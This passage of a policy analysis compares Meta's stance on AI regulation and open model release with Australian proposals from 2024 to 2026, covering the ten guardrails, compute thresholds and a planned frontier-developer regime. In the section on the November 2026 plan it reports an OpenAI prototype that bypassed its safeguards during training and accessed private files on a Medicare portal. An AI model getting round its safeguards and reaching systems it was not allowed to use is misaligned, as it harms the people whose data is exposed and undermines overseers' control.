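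By then Meta had a newer product, Muse Wonder, whose launch Riley had covered three days earlier in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026). In his report on Muse Spark Open, he named Muse Glimmer as Meta's previous open release, which implies that Muse Wonder's weights were not public. Meta then introduced Muse Ember, its smallest model, in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Most likely, Meta now sells access to some models first and publishes the weights of selected ones, sometimes after a delay.

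Zuckerberg's reasons have also shifted towards the balance of power. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that extreme concentration of power is the only safe path for AI. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. He also said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This could answer some doubts about Meta judging its own models, but Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open mentions only the company's framework, not review by the board.

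All this is consistent with what Meta told the NTIA in March 2024, but less consistent with what it told New South Wales. There Meta argued that a flourishing research community depends on "democratising access to the most sophisticated models", and left out the warning that it might withhold some of its own. Researchers could not download Muse Spark from April to October 2026. A government that regulated open models lightly to secure the benefits Meta described would be relying on a practice that Meta can suspend at any time.

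## The government's later proposals compared with Meta's position

Between January 2024 and November 2026 the Australian Government moved towards mandatory rules for AI, then away from them, then back towards a narrower set. By early December 2026 it had not passed a law imposing general AI safety duties on developers such as Meta.

### The interim response, January 2024

The Australian Government agreed with Meta on several points in its interim response. It thought many uses of AI needed no new rules, that low-risk uses should continue "largely unimpeded", and that Australian rules should work alongside those of other countries. But it concluded that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm.

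Among respondents to the consultation, industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones. Respondents broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems capable of causing harm.

The government promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings but did not commit to a law. It said it would also consider specific duties for frontier and general-purpose models, noting that Australian applications can contain models developed overseas. Australian products built on Meta's Llama are an example. In the meantime, the government would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard.

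Meta quoted the government's response in its March 2024 submission to New South Wales but still called existing laws effective. It therefore disagreed with the government's main finding as well as its timetable.

### The proposals paper, September 2024

The detailed proposal came eight months later, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to follow ten guardrails:

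1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying.
2. Identify risks and reduce them.
3. Secure the system and manage its data, including records of where the data came from.
4. Test the model before release and monitor the system afterwards.
5. Make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI makes or informs decisions about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI produced the content they see.
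7. Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results.
8. Share information about the system with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that outsiders can check.
10. Assess and certify compliance before putting the system on the market.

Guardrail 3 conflicted most directly with Meta's position. It would require developers to disclose their data sources, whereas Meta had warned against hasty requirements on data. Guardrail 9 would also require companies to tell the government when they train large, state-of-the-art models with potentially dangerous capabilities.

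The government's proposals gave two routes by which a system could be high risk, and one was its use. An organisation would judge this from the likely harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, and to society as a whole, including how severe and widespread the harm might be. This was fairly close to Meta's approach. Both referred to "similarly significant" effects, but the department traced that phrase to the EU's GDPR, so the shared wording is not evidence that it borrowed from Meta.

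The other route, which had no equivalent in Meta's approach, covered general-purpose models regardless of how they were used. The department reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a harm becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it.

The department was inconsistent about how many models this route would cover. It first described the category as "advanced, highly-capable" models, but later proposed guardrails for all general-purpose models. It also asked whether a threshold based on the computation used in training would work better, and suggested 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

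The choice of threshold mattered a great deal to Meta. A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words in the training data:

- The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That gives about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below both thresholds.
- The largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the lower threshold but below the higher one.

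**Open models.** The department did not decide how the guardrails should apply to openly released models. It asked what duties their developers and deployers should have, and how to define open source so that companies could not use the label to avoid regulation. The eSafety Commissioner had already registered an industry standard in June 2024 that places specific obligations on platforms that distribute open-source models. The standard covers only the most seriously harmful material, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content.

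Parliament could legislate the guardrails in three ways. It could add them to existing laws one sector at a time. It could pass a framework law with common definitions, which existing regulators would apply once other laws referred to it. Or it could pass a single AI Act with its own regulator, either a new body or an existing one.

The sector-by-sector option was closest to Meta's preference for existing law. It was also the least likely to affect Meta as a developer, because many Australian laws place duties on the businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. The department thought the framework law might also fail to cover developers. Only the AI Act would clearly create new powers over developers before a model reached the market.

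Meta's call for alignment with other countries also did little to help its case. The department drew mainly on the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, not on the rules of Japan, the US and Singapore, which Meta had suggested. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

### The Senate committee, November 2024

The Senate committee that had questioned Meta's executives in September 2024 reported in November. The majority recommended a dedicated AI Act and a list of high-risk uses that explicitly included general-purpose models, naming Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini as examples. It also wanted the definition of high risk to cover AI that affects people's rights at work.

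This was further from Meta's position than anything the government had decided on. It would also have put the model behind a recipe chatbot built on Llama in the same category as the model behind a medical one. The case for doing so is that the developer can fix some faults, such as bias from the training data, more easily than the thousands of businesses that use the model. But the duties would have to differ between models, or small developers would face much the same work as Meta.

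Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. They wanted safeguards that did not hinder jobs and productivity, and rejected the idea that all AI affecting people at work should count as high risk. Their view was closer to Meta's than the majority's was. The report did not bind the government.

### The National AI Plan, December 2025

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which did not adopt the ten mandatory guardrails. Instead, the government would build on existing laws, which it considered largely technology neutral, and add to them where it found gaps. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, it argued that targeted laws would let it respond quickly to new risks. It also wanted to give businesses certainty. It made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for identifying and responding to harms.

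This was the closest the government came to Meta's position. There is no evidence that Meta caused the change. Industry groups had generally preferred existing law since 2023, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission had recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the government had reviewed the gaps in the law. Meta had made a submission to the commission's inquiry, but so had Google and many others.

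In addition to relying on existing regulators, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to evaluate emerging capabilities and share information about risks, as it announced in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute let the government examine models directly, but companies had no general duty to submit them.

### The plan for frontier developers, November 2026

The Australian Government returned to legislation in July 2026, when its *AI in Australia's interests* promised a set of national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that the standards would include energy rules for data centres and a requirement for AI companies to compensate Australian creatives, which Guiao had wanted in 2023. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards.

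The government developed the safety part of the standards after a security breach. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public website with data on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model as a prototype that bypassed its safeguards during training and got into a section holding private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI later apologised.

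Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November he announced a new AI safety regulator and a set of duties for frontier developers. Companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
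- identify and manage serious risks;
- disclose their safety and security frameworks on an ongoing basis;
- notify the government quickly of incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

The breach probably influenced the content of these duties more than the decision to legislate them, since the government had promised national standards two months before it heard from OpenAI.

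The incident is a problem for Meta's approach in two ways. Meta wanted most duties to begin when somebody puts AI to a risky use, but this model was still in training and had no deployer. Meta also wanted to rely on existing law, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. But the incident provides little evidence about open release, because OpenAI had not published the model's weights.

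None of the new duties is law yet. According to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027. It has not said how large the penalties will be. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, though some commit it only to considering a change. One suggestion was a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company whose model behaves harmfully if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

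Independent evaluation will also need skilled staff. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, and that the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do this.

### Whether the plan would cover Meta

The government has not named Meta or explained how it would treat open models. ABC News reports that the standards would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and that the government uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced models at any given time.

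Meta operates in Australia and develops advanced models, so the proposed duties would probably cover it. It is less clear which of its models they would cover. An old Llama model is no longer at the cutting edge, and Muse Spark Open might not qualify either, given Lambert's view that the best American open models are somewhat behind. Muse Wonder is a more likely candidate. If the duties apply to companies rather than individual models, Meta might have to meet them for its weaker models too.

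The duties would also fit open release unevenly:

- **Evaluation** could work well if it took place before release, when Meta could still withhold the weights. The government has not said when it would happen.
- **Security controls** could mean protecting unreleased weights from theft, which Meta can do. If they also mean controlling how people run a model after release, Meta could not comply for copies on private computers.
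- **Incident reporting** would cover only what Meta learns about. It may never hear of an incident involving someone else's copy.

A "failure to prevent" offence could matter more to Meta than any of these. If somebody removed a model's safeguards and the model then caused harm, a court might have to decide whether testing before release and a licence banning misuse were reasonable steps.

### How each stage compares

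| Stage | New or existing law | Trigger | Who assesses risk | Duties on the model's developer | Fit with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2024 | Existing law first | Risky use | Usually the system's provider | Apparently none at release | Japan, US, Singapore |
| Interim response, January 2024 | Undecided | Risky use; possibly frontier and general-purpose models | Undecided | Under consideration | Wanted compatible rules |
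| Proposals paper, September 2024 | New duties, through existing laws or a new one | Risky use, or being a general-purpose model | Organisations classify uses; developers, third parties or government certify | Testing, data records, information for deployers, certification | Close to the EU and Canada |
| Senate majority, November 2024 | New AI Act | List of high-risk uses, including general-purpose models | Left to the Act | High-risk duties by default | Preferred the option modelled on Canada |
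| National AI Plan, December 2025 | Existing law, with targeted additions | Harms as they emerge | Each organisation | No general new duties | Keep international obligations |
| Frontier plan, November 2026 | New law, not yet introduced | Capability | Independent evaluators | Evaluation, security, disclosure, incident reports | Australia as "first mover" |

The November 2026 plan differs from Meta's position most clearly on what triggers new duties and who does the assessing. But it is narrower than the 2024 proposal. It would leave most businesses that use AI under existing law, as Meta wanted, and put new duties on a small group of developers that probably includes Meta.

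Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" suggests less interest in harmonisation, though the plan is less unusual than that implies. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. A company that complies with the European rules may already meet some of Australia's requirements, depending on how Australia drafts them.

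It is unconfirmed whether Meta responded to the proposals paper. ABC News, The Straits Times and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) include no response from the company in their reports of the November 2026 announcement. Meta's June 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission comes closest to a later statement of its views. In it, Meta supported voluntary frontier commitments, but that does not mean it accepted a regulator that can enforce them.

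### An example: screening job applicants

Suppose a software firm adapts a Llama model into a tool that reads CVs and rejects unsuitable applicants, and an Australian recruiter buys it. The tool turns out to rank women lower than equally qualified men. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites a similar real case, an AI hiring program that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men.

Under Meta's scheme, the hiring tool would probably count as high risk, because losing a chance at a job is plausibly a "similarly significant" effect. The software firm or the recruiter would assess the tool, depending on which counts as the provider. The law might then require explanations, audits and a way to appeal. Meta would probably have no new obligations. These are inferences from Meta's general principles, since it did not discuss this case.

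**Under the 2024 proposal,** there is less to infer about the tool itself. The department gave an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job as an example of a high-risk system. It also counted anyone who adapts a model as a developer, so the duties would fall roughly as follows:

- The recruiter, as deployer, would tell applicants that it uses AI, give them a way to complain, train the staff who oversee the tool, and report problems to the developer.
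- The software firm, as a developer, would test the tool, keep records of its data and design, and certify it before sale.
- Meta, as the developer of a general-purpose model, would manage risks inherent in the model, such as bias, and tell the software firm about its limitations. This assumes that the government would have applied the guardrails to open models in full, which it had not decided.

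This division gives several people a chance to catch the fault. The software firm might find it in testing, and a rejected applicant would at least know that AI was involved. The link back to Meta is the weak point. A recruiter can report the problem to the software firm, but the firm may have downloaded Llama without dealing with Meta, and Meta cannot correct the firm's copy.

The 2026 plan would probably impose no new duties on anyone if the hiring tool used an old Llama model, because the recruiter and the software firm are not frontier developers and the model is not at the frontier. If the firm had used Meta's most advanced model, Meta might have to submit it for evaluation, but a test for dangerous capabilities would not necessarily reveal bias in hiring.

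Existing law would still apply in each case. Discrimination law covers the recruiter's treatment of women, though an applicant would first have to discover the problem. A privacy reform Parliament passed in 2024 may help a little with that. From 10 December 2026, the starting date Mills gives, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The reform does not entitle an applicant to an explanation of a particular rejection, and the Act exempts most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less, so a small recruiter might not have to disclose anything.
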